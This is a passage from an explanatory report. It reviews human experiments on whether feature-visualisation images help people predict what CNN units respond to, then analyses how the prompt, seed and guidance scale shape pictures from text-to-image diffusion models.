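The first experiment covered 45 channels and had ten participants, all with experience of convolutional networks. They chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with dream images and 92 per cent with photographs. Without reference images, they scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. If people either know an answer or guess at random, they knew 64 per cent of the answers with dream images and 84 per cent with photographs. With photographs, participants were also more confident when they were right, and about 3.7 seconds faster.

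The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them laypeople, and covered 80 channels. With all 18 references, participants scored 72 per cent with dream images and 91 per cent with photographs. With a single reference picture, they scored about 65 and 73 per cent. Laypeople did about as well as experts.

The gain from dream images is good evidence that the network contributes to them, because the search used the same rules and settings for every channel.

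The photographs had an advantage, though, because the references and the correct answers came from the same collection. If a channel responds to feathers, both will usually show birds, and a viewer can match bird to bird without knowing that the feathers matter. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are meant to help people understand how units behave on natural pictures. That is reasonable, but their task therefore can't measure how well a picture separates causes from correlates, which is the main advantage claimed for dream images.

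The dream images also activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. The team tried stopping the search once the activations matched, but the resulting pictures had much less colour contrast and hardly any meaningful features.

### Covering part of a photograph

Much the same group ran a better test of causes in their next experiment, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, covering part of each with a square. In one copy they placed the square where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. If a unit responds to a bird's feathers and not to the branch, someone who understands this should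 choose the copy with the branch covered.

The analysis covered 50 online participants in each of five conditions, and each person completed 18 main trials. Depending on the condition, participants saw nine dream images, nine photographs, a mixture of both, photographs blurred everywhere except in one important patch, or no references.

| Experiment | No references | Dream images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
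| Two photographs, first experiment (Borowski and colleagues) | Near 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Two photographs, second experiment, 18 references | Not tested | 72% | 91% |
| Two covered copies (Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

All four kinds of reference picture gave nearly the same result, and all were significantly better than having no references. But the gain was small. Without references, people got 40 per cent of answers wrong, and dream images reduced those errors by a little over a sixth. Someone with no information about the unit could have got 63 per cent right by always choosing the copy in which the main object was still visible, or by always choosing the one whose square hid less variation in the pixels.

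If dream images isolated causes better than photographs do, this task should have shown it, unless the squares were too coarse. Each was 90 pixels wide and covered about 16 per cent of a photograph 224 pixels wide, so a single square could hide both a cause and whatever appears next to it. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also found large differences between units. People did well on one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, for example, but performed close to chance on many others.

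The result may also depend on the visualisation method, since MACO and VITAL did better than earlier methods in the similar tests described above.

### Larger and newer networks

The experiments described so far used a classifier from 2014. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph task with nine networks. These ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some had learned from 400 million pictures instead of about one million. The researchers chose 84 units at random from each network, and 30 people judged each unit. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

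With photographs as references, people scored about 80 per cent for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to predict than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs were slightly harder. Dream images helped less than photographs did for every network tested with both.

Comparisons between networks based on dream images partly reflect the researchers' choices. The usual method had been tuned mainly on GoogLeNet, and its settings didn't work well on other networks. The researchers therefore chose the number of steps and how strongly to push for diverse images separately for each unit, but kept other parts of the method. They left two vision transformers out of the dream-image condition because the method didn't produce coherent pictures for them. If people predict a network's behavior poorly, the cause could therefore be its units or a search that suits GoogLeNet better.

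One comparison suggests that the network's weights affect how much people can learn from its dream images. Given each network's dream images, people predicted the behaviour of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 significantly better than that of an ordinary ResNet-50. This fits the earlier argument that adversarial training removes the fine patterns that dominate an unrestricted search. The training seems to have made the images more informative as well as easier to recognise, although photographs were still much more useful.

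Predictions became much worse when the task was slightly harder. Instead of the most and least activating photographs, the researchers used ones near the 99th and 1st percentiles. In a training set of 1.2 million photographs, about 12,000 would activate the unit more strongly than one at the 99th percentile. For the two networks tested this way, people shown dream images did little better than guessing, and people shown photographs instead also did much worse than on the easier task. This would be expected if the pictures show what activates a unit most and least but not how it responds in between, which Geirhos and colleagues' theorem allows.

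### What the newest studies measure

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a weakness in the two-photograph task. They replaced the photographs that activate a unit most with ones from the exact middle of its range, which should reveal little about what the unit responds to. Participants still scored 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for the vision transformer ViT-B/32. Apparently participants used the weakly activating references to rule out the wrong answer.

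The new baselines reverse the order of two networks in the 2023 study. ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 scored 80, but measured from the new baselines, ResNet-50 gains 23 points and ViT-B/32 gains 26 or 27. Both differences between the networks are under 10 points, which the 2023 team had set as the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

It matters less to the question of where the content comes from. A dream image made for low activation also depends on the network, so somebody who uses it to eliminate an answer has still learned what the unit doesn't respond to.

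Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two new tasks. People either clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected a feature to be active or described the feature in words. The features came from sparse autoencoders, separate models trained to rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few items from a long list. The analysis included 377 people and six vision transformers. The table gives scores for the clicking task, where 50 is chance and 100 is the maximum, and people's average confidence in their descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 5.

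| Network | Score for clicking | Confidence in descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labelled photographs | 86 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, a smaller version | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 3.68 |

The four general-purpose models did worse than the ordinary classifier of similar size, which again suggests that newer networks aren't easier to understand. We can't tell from the scores how much the dream images helped, because every participant saw a MACO picture together with nine photographs and maps of where the feature was active in them.

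Other recent studies use the easier test of whether pictures seem clear. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students without specialist knowledge looked at visualisations of features and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether each was interpretable. Recruiting outsiders reduces the risk that researchers favour their own features. But the students didn't have to predict anything, so they could also have answered "Yes" to a picture whose content came entirely from a prior.

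The studies from 2020 to 2023 therefore remain important evidence on how dream images compare with photographs. They support the view that dream images contain information about units, but usually no more than a viewer could get from photographs.

### Photographs as an alternative

Using the photographs that most activate a unit avoids many of the problems with dream images, because researchers don't have to choose starting noise, a step size or a smoothness rule. They can also show photographs from anywhere in the unit's range of activation, as *Feature Visualization* points out, whereas a search normally produces only the extremes.

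The researcher influences the result by choosing the collection of photographs that the network ranks. Everything visible in a photograph comes from the scene and the photographer, and the network contributes only the ranking. Replacing the network's weights would change which photographs rank highest, but not the photographs themselves.

A collection can also lack what a unit responds to most. Suppose the unit responds best to a pattern that appears in one photograph in 100,000. A random collection of 50,000 photographs, the size of the set that Borowski and colleagues used, would have a 61 per cent chance of containing no example. In a collection of 1.2 million, the chance would be about 6 in a million. A search could in principle find the pattern without any example, if its rules allow it.

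Photographs also show what a unit responds to alongside things that merely tend to appear with it, and a larger collection doesn't necessarily separate the two. The 2023 study gives the example of a unit that responds to feathers. More photographs of birds wouldn't show that the unit responds to feathers rather than to birds. A photograph of a feather pillow would, but only if the collection contains one and it ranks high enough for somebody to see it.

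In the covering experiment, people shown five photographs and four dream images did no better than people shown only photographs or only dream images. But participants had no chance to form a guess and look for photographs that would contradict it, which is how a researcher would probably use the two together.

### Tuning and selection

Researchers keep changing their methods until the pictures look good, trying new rules and keeping those that make the pictures easier to understand. An essay by the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems describes this as a second search on top of the one that changes the pixels. It compares the process to trying many statistical analyses and publishing the one that gives a significant result. The essay concludes that clear pictures can't confirm that a network has learned features people can understand, since researchers chose the method because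 it produced clear pictures.

That criticism is right about the pictures themselves, but it applies much less to prediction experiments. A method tuned for beauty can still fail to help people predict how a randomly chosen unit will respond, as the 2017 recipe did when the photographs were slightly less extreme. Tuning is a problem mainly when researchers use the same judgement, that a picture makes sense, both to develop the method and to prove that it works.

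Even after researchers settle on a method, they still choose which pictures to show. *Feature Visualization* includes pictures for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of a layer's units. According to the caption, the authors hand-picked these pictures for interpretability. Suppose one random direction in 20 gives a picture that looks meaningful. A researcher who makes 200 pictures can expect ten good ones, enough to fill a figure. The figure could be the same if half of all directions looked meaningful. It would show that interpretable directions exist, but not how common they are. The article gives a fuller view of channels, with pictures of all of them in an appendix.

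Borowski and colleagues tested whether hand-picking channels affects how well people predict a network's responses. They or Olah and colleagues had chosen nine of the 45 channels for their clear pictures. People did slightly better on these nine. The difference was significant when the researchers analysed dream images and photographs together (p = 0.035), but not for dream images alone (p = 0.18) or photographs alone (p = 0.59). With ten participants and so few channels, the results suggest that a small effect is likely and a large one unlikely. The test doesn't cover other kinds of selection, such as publishing the best of several runs for the same channel.

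### What viewers add

People readily see faces and animals in clouds, and a dream image has many of the same vague shapes. If one viewer describes a swirl as a dog's ear and another describes it as a shell, the difference comes from the viewers.

Borowski and colleagues asked participants to rate, from −100 to 100, how intuitively the dream images for three channels explained the photographs that activate those channels. The ratings varied greatly and averaged near zero, even though the team had chosen the three from the hand-picked channels. In the covering experiment, people who used dream images agreed relatively little about which copy to choose.

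People's confidence isn't a reliable guide to whether they're right, either. In the 2023 study, confident answers were more often correct than less confident ones for almost all networks when people used photographs, but for at most two networks when they used dream images. In the newer study by Colin and colleagues, people were most confident about DINOv2, the network with the lowest clicking score.

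Asking several people to describe an image partly guards against one person's imagination. Zhou and colleagues hid the names of the methods from their raters, the four people and two AI models, and measured how similar the descriptions were. But people can all agree that a cloud looks like a camel, so agreement is evidence that a picture is clear, not that the description fits the unit.

### Better ways to choose and check

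Sampling units at random prevents researchers from choosing the clearest cases. In the 2023 study, the team first drew a layer at random and then a unit within it, so that layers with many units didn't dominate. In their pilot, the standard deviation of scores between units was 15 points. With an average over 84 units, the choice of units therefore adds a standard error of about 1.6 points. With nine units, it would add 5 points, even if they were chosen at random rather than by hand.

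Using several random seeds for each unit makes it harder to publish a lucky run. If an eye appears in all ten independent runs, the procedure probably produces one at least 74 per cent of the time, since a lower rate would give ten out of ten less than 5 per cent of the time. The eye could still come from a prior, because every run uses the same prior.

An untrained network can help to rule that out. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) includes one in an experiment with photographs. People see 24 photographs that activate a channel strongly or weakly, then choose which of two other groups matches them. The same comparison with dream images, all made with the same rules, would show how well people can predict units that have learned nothing.

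Researchers can also write down their predictions before checking them. Someone who thinks a channel responds to fur rather than dogs could collect ten pairs of photographs, each pairing a fur coat with a short-haired dog, and predict that the coat will activate the channel more in every pair. Guessing would get nine or ten pairs right only about 1 per cent of the time. The choice of pairs matters as much as the number, because a long-haired dog could activate the channel under either explanation.

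## How much of a picture made from a text prompt comes from the prompt?

Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Midjourney also turn random noise into pictures, but without the search that a dream image requires, because their networks were trained to produce pictures from captions. Diffusion models like these appeared earlier in this report as priors for studying other networks. Here, a user makes a picture by supplying a prompt, a random seed, a setting called the guidance scale and sometimes a source image.

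### From noise to picture

To train a diffusion model, developers mix a picture x₀ with random noise ε,

x = αx₀ + σε, with α² + σ² = 1,

and adjust the weights until the network can predict ε from the mixture, the noise level and the caption. Generation runs in the opposite direction. It starts from pure noise, which *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares to television static, and the seed fixes that noise. Each step then goes as follows:

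1. The network predicts the noise in the current picture.
2. The program subtracts the predicted noise to get a rough estimate of the finished picture.
3. It mixes this estimate with a smaller amount of the predicted noise and passes the result to the next step.

Suppose one value in the picture is 1.02, with α = 0.6 and σ = 0.8, and the network predicts noise of 0.9. The estimated finished value is (1.02 − 0.8 × 0.9)/0.6 = 0.5. If the next step has α = 0.8 and σ = 0.6, the new value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.94. Most current programs do this on a compressed version of the picture and expand it into pixels at the end.

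The network's output specifies how to change the picture at each step, so no step needs a gradient. When the noise is heavy, many pictures could be underneath it, and the best estimate is their average. A caption such as "a horse" narrows the set of pictures to average over. The caption doesn't describe manes or hooves, so everything the picture shows of them comes from the weights.

### What the guidance scale does

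During training, developers occasionally replace the caption with an empty one, so the same network learns to predict noise with and without a prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed combining the two predictions at every step. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) gives the formula in its usual form:

ε = ε(no prompt) + s[ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt)].

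If the network predicts 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a guidance scale of s = 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95.

| Scale s | Combined prediction | Influence of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | None |
| 1 | 0.3 | What the network learned in training |
| 3 | 0.5 | Exaggerated |
| 7.5 | 0.95 | Strongly exaggerated |

Papers write the scale in different ways. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) multiply the prompted prediction by γ and the unprompted one by 1 − γ. This gives the same result, since 7.5 × 0.3 − 6.5 × 0.2 is also 0.95. *Generative Models* (2026) uses λ for the scale, and zero again means that the program ignores the prompt. Other papers set zero at the ordinary prompted prediction, so their 0 corresponds to s = 1 and their 6.5 to s = 7.5.

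A high scale makes pictures better but less varied, a trade-off that Ho and Salimans described. Guidance multiplies every difference that the prompt makes, including differences the user didn't ask for, so the scale affects more than how closely the picture follows the prompt. The two weights add up to 1, so the same formula applies to the estimates of the finished picture. Suppose a patch has an estimated redness of 0.3 without a prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "a flower", because many photographed flowers are red. With s = 3, its redness becomes 0.3 + 3 × 0.2 = 0.9, although the user didn't ask for red.

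Pfrommer and colleagues measured something like this on FLUX-Klein-9B. They chose prompts whose pictures split almost evenly between two versions at s = 1, such as a subject facing left or right, or a flower in one of two colours. For each prompt, they generated pictures from the same 512 starting noises at s = 1 and at higher scales. As the scale rose, one version became more common, though the other never disappeared completely. The more common version was the one the model drew when they removed the broad, low-frequency part of the starting noise, so it can be seen as the model's typical picture for that prompt.

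A vision-language model did the counting, and the prompts were chosen for their even split, so the size of the effect may not be typical. But I think it's important that raising the guidance scale strengthened the model's own tendency to make the subject face a particular way, as well as the prompt's influence. The prompt didn't specify which way the subject should face.

### Pictures without a prompt

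Giving a diffusion model an empty prompt is equivalent to searching for a dream image without a target. In *Acquire and then Adapt*, Deng, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave FLUX an empty prompt and random noise to make training data for a program that repairs damaged photographs. The model produced images of cars, portraits, anime characters, animals, plants, food, buildings, furniture, the sea and sunsets.

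FLUX doesn't need a prompt to produce recognisable objects. The knowledge of what a car looks like is in the weights, and with the prompt and the model held constant, only the noise can determine whether a run ends in a car or a sunset. We can't tell from the list how often each subject appears, because Deng and colleagues show dozens of examples without counting subjects, and they filtered the pictures with automatic quality scores before using them. Quality also probably varies between models, since Pfrommer and colleagues describe pictures made without a condition as generally much worse than those made with one.

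### One prompt with many seeds, one seed with many prompts

The largest experiment on seeds is *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024). It paired each of 1,024 seeds with each of 22,512 prompts on two models, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SDXL Turbo, producing about 46 million pictures. This let the researchers hold either the seed or the prompt constant and vary the other.

For one part of the study, the researchers wrote 880 simple prompts by combining 40 objects with 22 modifiers, such as "a red truck" and "a wooden truck". They then located the object in each picture. With the same seed, a horse stayed in roughly the same place whatever the modifier, and a bowl kept roughly the same size and depth. These properties changed when the researchers used the same prompt with different seeds. The seed therefore had much more effect on the layout than the modifier did, partly because words like "wooden"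 don't specify a layout. A prompt that does, such as "a horse in the far left corner", would be a harder test of the seed's influence.

Seeds also affected style. Some made Stable Diffusion 2.0 produce greyscale pictures or add borders for many prompts, and others made SDXL Turbo put a white sky at the top. Image quality on Stable Diffusion 2.0 varied too, from an FID of 21.6 for the best seed to 32.0 for the worst. The seeds ranked similarly on a second set of prompts, so chance can't explain much of the difference.

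A classifier given only the finished picture could identify the seed more than 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. The seed therefore leaves a detectable trace in the picture, but the trace may be too faint for a person to see. The researchers' maps of which parts of a picture the classifier relied on were hard to interpret.

They also switched from one seed to another partway through, and concluded that only the starting noise matters, not the noise that the program adds later. I put little weight on this conclusion because they used a sampling method called DDIM, which in its standard form adds no noise after the start. With that method, switching seeds partway through would change nothing in any model.

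The prompt has more control over which objects appear, but the seed can interfere. In *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024), also about Stable Diffusion, each seed tended to place objects in its own areas of the picture. Seed 50 left room for objects side by side, and 14 of its 16 pictures were correct. Seed 23 often left objects very little space or lost them altogether, and only 3 of 16 were correct. These two seeds illustrate a contrast, so most seeds probably differ less.

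*VisualPrompter* (2025), a paper about rewriting prompts automatically, seems to contradict this. It tested two text-to-image models with five seeds and over a thousand prompts, and the average scores barely changed between seeds. It concludes that seeds may affect layout but have little effect on content. However, an average can hide differences between individual pictures. If one seed leaves the dog out of ten pictures and another leaves the cat out of ten others, both get the same average. Five seeds are also unlikely to include the extremes of a set of 1,024.

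These experiments suggest that when a prompt names objects, it mostly determines which ones appear, and the seed mostly determines where they go. A prompt can also set the style, such as cubism. If it doesn't mention style, the look of the picture comes from what the model learned, though the seed occasionally influences it. The detailed evidence on seeds comes from older models, and newer ones may follow the prompt more closely.

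### Why layout comes first

The arithmetic of the noise helps to explain why the seed affects layout so much. Unlike a photograph, the noise is equally strong at all frequencies. Take the standard deviations from the earlier Gaussian example, 10 for a low-frequency wave and 1 for a high-frequency one, and mix the picture with noise:

| Stage of generation | α | Low frequency | High frequency | Noise |
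|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the start | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.995 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Near the end | 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.44 |

Near the start, the network can estimate only broad shapes, because finer details are weaker than the noise. But the starting image is pure noise. If the random seed happens to produce a slightly bright area in the upper half, the network treats it as weak evidence of a sky, and later steps build on that sky. This resembles the way DeepDream turns a cloud into a bird, although here the starting shape is random rather than chosen by a person.

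Experiments on a more recent model fit this order. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a language model to read the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium partway through generation and answer questions about the finished picture. They tested it after 6, 13 and 21 of the 28 steps. It did about equally well at all three stages on questions about things the prompt mentioned, but generally did better at later stages on questions about things the prompt left open.

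The language model's answers about layout, lighting and viewpoint improved little after step 6, apparently because the image model had settled these early. Answers about textures, clothing, hair and colours improved much more. When the researchers withheld the activations or swapped them between pictures, the answers were consistently poor, so the language model wasn't just guessing from the questions. The experiment shows when information becomes readable, but not where it came from. Finding out whether the seed or the prompt fixed a viewpoint by step 6 would require changing one of them and comparing the results.

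### Starting from a source image

In a common method for using a source image, the program adds noise to the image and starts denoising partway through, rather than starting from static. A strength setting controls how much noise it adds. The table above also applies to the source image. At α = 0.9, the noise is weaker than both the layout and the fine detail, so most of the source should survive. At α = 0.6, the layout is still clear but the noise is stronger than the detail, so the model must supply new detail that fits the prompt. At α = 0.1, the source has little more influence than the seed.

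This is a calculation for two invented waves, not a measurement. Measuring the effect would require keeping the prompt and seed fixed and changing only the strength.

Other systems use the source image as a reference and may not start from a noisy copy of it. *SCHEMA for Gemini 3 Pro Image* (2026), a guide to writing prompts for Google's image model, reports that the model reinterprets a reference image instead of copying it. When users feed each result back in as the next reference, small artefacts appear after the first edit, and smudges and lost detail are obvious by the third. The guide calls this a property of diffusion models in general, but its evidence is a description of one product.

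### What a vague prompt leaves to the model

When Yamamoto and colleagues used the prompt "capital letter a", the letter came out dark green. A prompt always leaves most of a picture for the model and the seed to fill in. The extreme case is a prompt that means nothing to the model.

Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, wrote 130 prompts for Midjourney, including invented names, misspelt words, web addresses and words in Finnish and Tagalog. They made four pictures from each with version 6.1 and a fixed seed. Ten motifs recurred across unrelated prompts, including a portrait of a woman with a bird in place of a hat. When two prompts produced the same motif, the choice between them therefore contributed almost nothing to the picture.

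Simonen and colleagues also varied other ingredients in small tests that they judged by eye:

| What they changed | What happened to the default picture |
|---|---|
| The seed | Different pictures with some shared motifs |
| The style, for example "in the style of cubism" | A new look with the same motif |
| The rest of the prompt, by adding familiar words | The familiar words took over |
| The version, from 6.1 to 6.0 | Very similar pictures |
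| The version, from 6.1 to 5.1 or 5.2 | More surreal or abstract pictures with similar motifs |

To find out whether this happens in ordinary use, they collected 757,728 pictures that Midjourney users had made from prompts of at most 25 characters. A program grouped pictures that looked alike and kept only the groups with dissimilar prompts. It found 4,715 groups containing 36,243 pictures, just under 5 per cent of the collection. The researchers warn that this isn't the rate for Midjourney as a whole, where many users write long prompts.

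The figure may also be too high for the short prompts. The program used a language model trained mainly on English to compare prompts, but fewer than half of the prompts were in English. It could therefore treat "dog" and "cane", Italian for dog, as unrelated, and count two correct pictures of dogs as a default.

None of the ten motifs from the first experiment appeared in this collection. Simonen and colleagues attribute this to the fixed seed, since most users' pictures start from random seeds. The woman with the bird was therefore what Midjourney version 6.1 tended to produce from the starting noise set by that seed when the prompt gave no usable guidance, rather than simply Midjourney's default.

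Viewers can credit the prompt with content that came from somewhere else. In a study with 48 people, Simonen and colleagues showed participants a picture alongside a prompt for a woman in a white dress "with a black raven on top of her head", but they had made the picture with the nonsense word "Greagoft" in place of "raven". The result looked almost as if it could include a raven, and participants gave it an average of 4.9 out of 7 for satisfaction, compared with 4.6 for a picture made from exactly the prompt they saw. The altered prompt still contained "black" and "on top of her head", which probably helped. When the researchers replaced "leaves and flowers" in another prompt and the difference was easier to see, the average fell to 2.6.

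### Feeding captions back in

If a model fills every gap in a prompt with something typical, repeating the process should make the pictures more and more typical. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) tested this in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*. The image model SDXL drew a picture from a prompt, the captioning model LLaVA described it in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt.

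The researchers began with 100 prompts that a search program had selected to be as different from each other as possible. They ran each prompt at seven temperatures, which control how random the captions are, for a total of 700 runs of 100 rounds each. SDXL used a guidance scale of 7.5 throughout. One run began with a prime minister reading strategy documents, moved on to people in a library and ended with a luxurious red room.

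Hintze and colleagues measured how far the descriptions moved from the original prompts. By the end of the runs, the descriptions were at a distance of 0.85 to 0.87 from their own starting prompts, almost as far as two unrelated starting prompts were from each other on average (about 0.90). The change from one round to the next levelled off after about 20 rounds.

The final descriptions fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, city streets at night and palatial rooms. The researchers call the results "visual elevator music". Their pictures clearly show the drift towards familiar scenes, but the number 12 is less reliable. When they analysed the temperatures separately, they found 14 to 20 groups at each. Combining the runs can't reduce the number of motifs, so the lower total must come from the counting method. Some groups are also broad, such as sports and action,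 or landscapes and animals, so "nearly identical" overstates how similar the runs' endpoints were.

A smaller loop in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) settled even faster. It started from either text or photographs of people showing different emotions, and consecutive pictures were generally quite similar from the second round on. But a loop can settle and still keep its subject, and two portraits will score as fairly similar anyway.

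### Image model, captioner or loop?

Hintze and colleagues repeated the experiment with all 16 pairings of four image models and four captioners, running each pairing 40 times. They then calculated how much of the variation in round-to-round change each factor explained.

| Factor | Share of the variation |
|---|---|
| Captioner | 13.6% |
| Image model | 0.2% |
| Particular combination of the two | 0.8% |
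| Unexplained | 85.4% |

The table measures how much the descriptions change per round, not what they change into, so it doesn't show that the captioner produces the motifs. The distances are also between the captioner's own texts, so a captioner that varies its wording would get a higher drift score even if the pictures stayed the same. All 16 combinations still ended in groups of similar pictures, with slight differences between them.

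Counting the models also overstates their variety, because one of the image models, SSD-1B, is a compressed version of SDXL, and two of the captioners are versions of LLaVA. Hintze suspects that the motifs come largely from a bias in the training pictures, which reflect what people photograph, as he told Scimex in *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer*. That is plausible, but testing it would require models trained on different collections.

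The instructions to the captioner may also affect the pictures. The researchers asked LLaVA to describe each picture "in vivid, artistic terms". That instruction may well lead the captioner to describe a plain sea as a stormy one, and the image model then draws the storm. Asking for a plain list of objects and their positions would test this. The 50-word limit matters too, because the image model must again fill in whatever the caption omits.

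Repeating the loop can turn a weak tendency into a strong one. Suppose that in each round, a picture without a lighthouse has a 2 per cent chance of gaining one, and a picture with a lighthouse has a 0.1 per cent chance of losing it. If no run starts with a lighthouse, 2 per cent of runs show one after the first round and 84 per cent after a hundred. The repetition explains why so many runs end with a lighthouse, but the 2 per cent chance in each round must come from the models and their instructions.

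The same example fits the results when the researchers let some runs continue for up to 1,000 rounds. According to Scimex, the pictures usually became stable after about 100 rounds, then sometimes jumped to a different generic motif several hundred rounds later. A user who types a prompt and keeps the first picture has gone through only one round, so that picture may follow the prompt closely even if the loop always ends in lighthouses and palaces.
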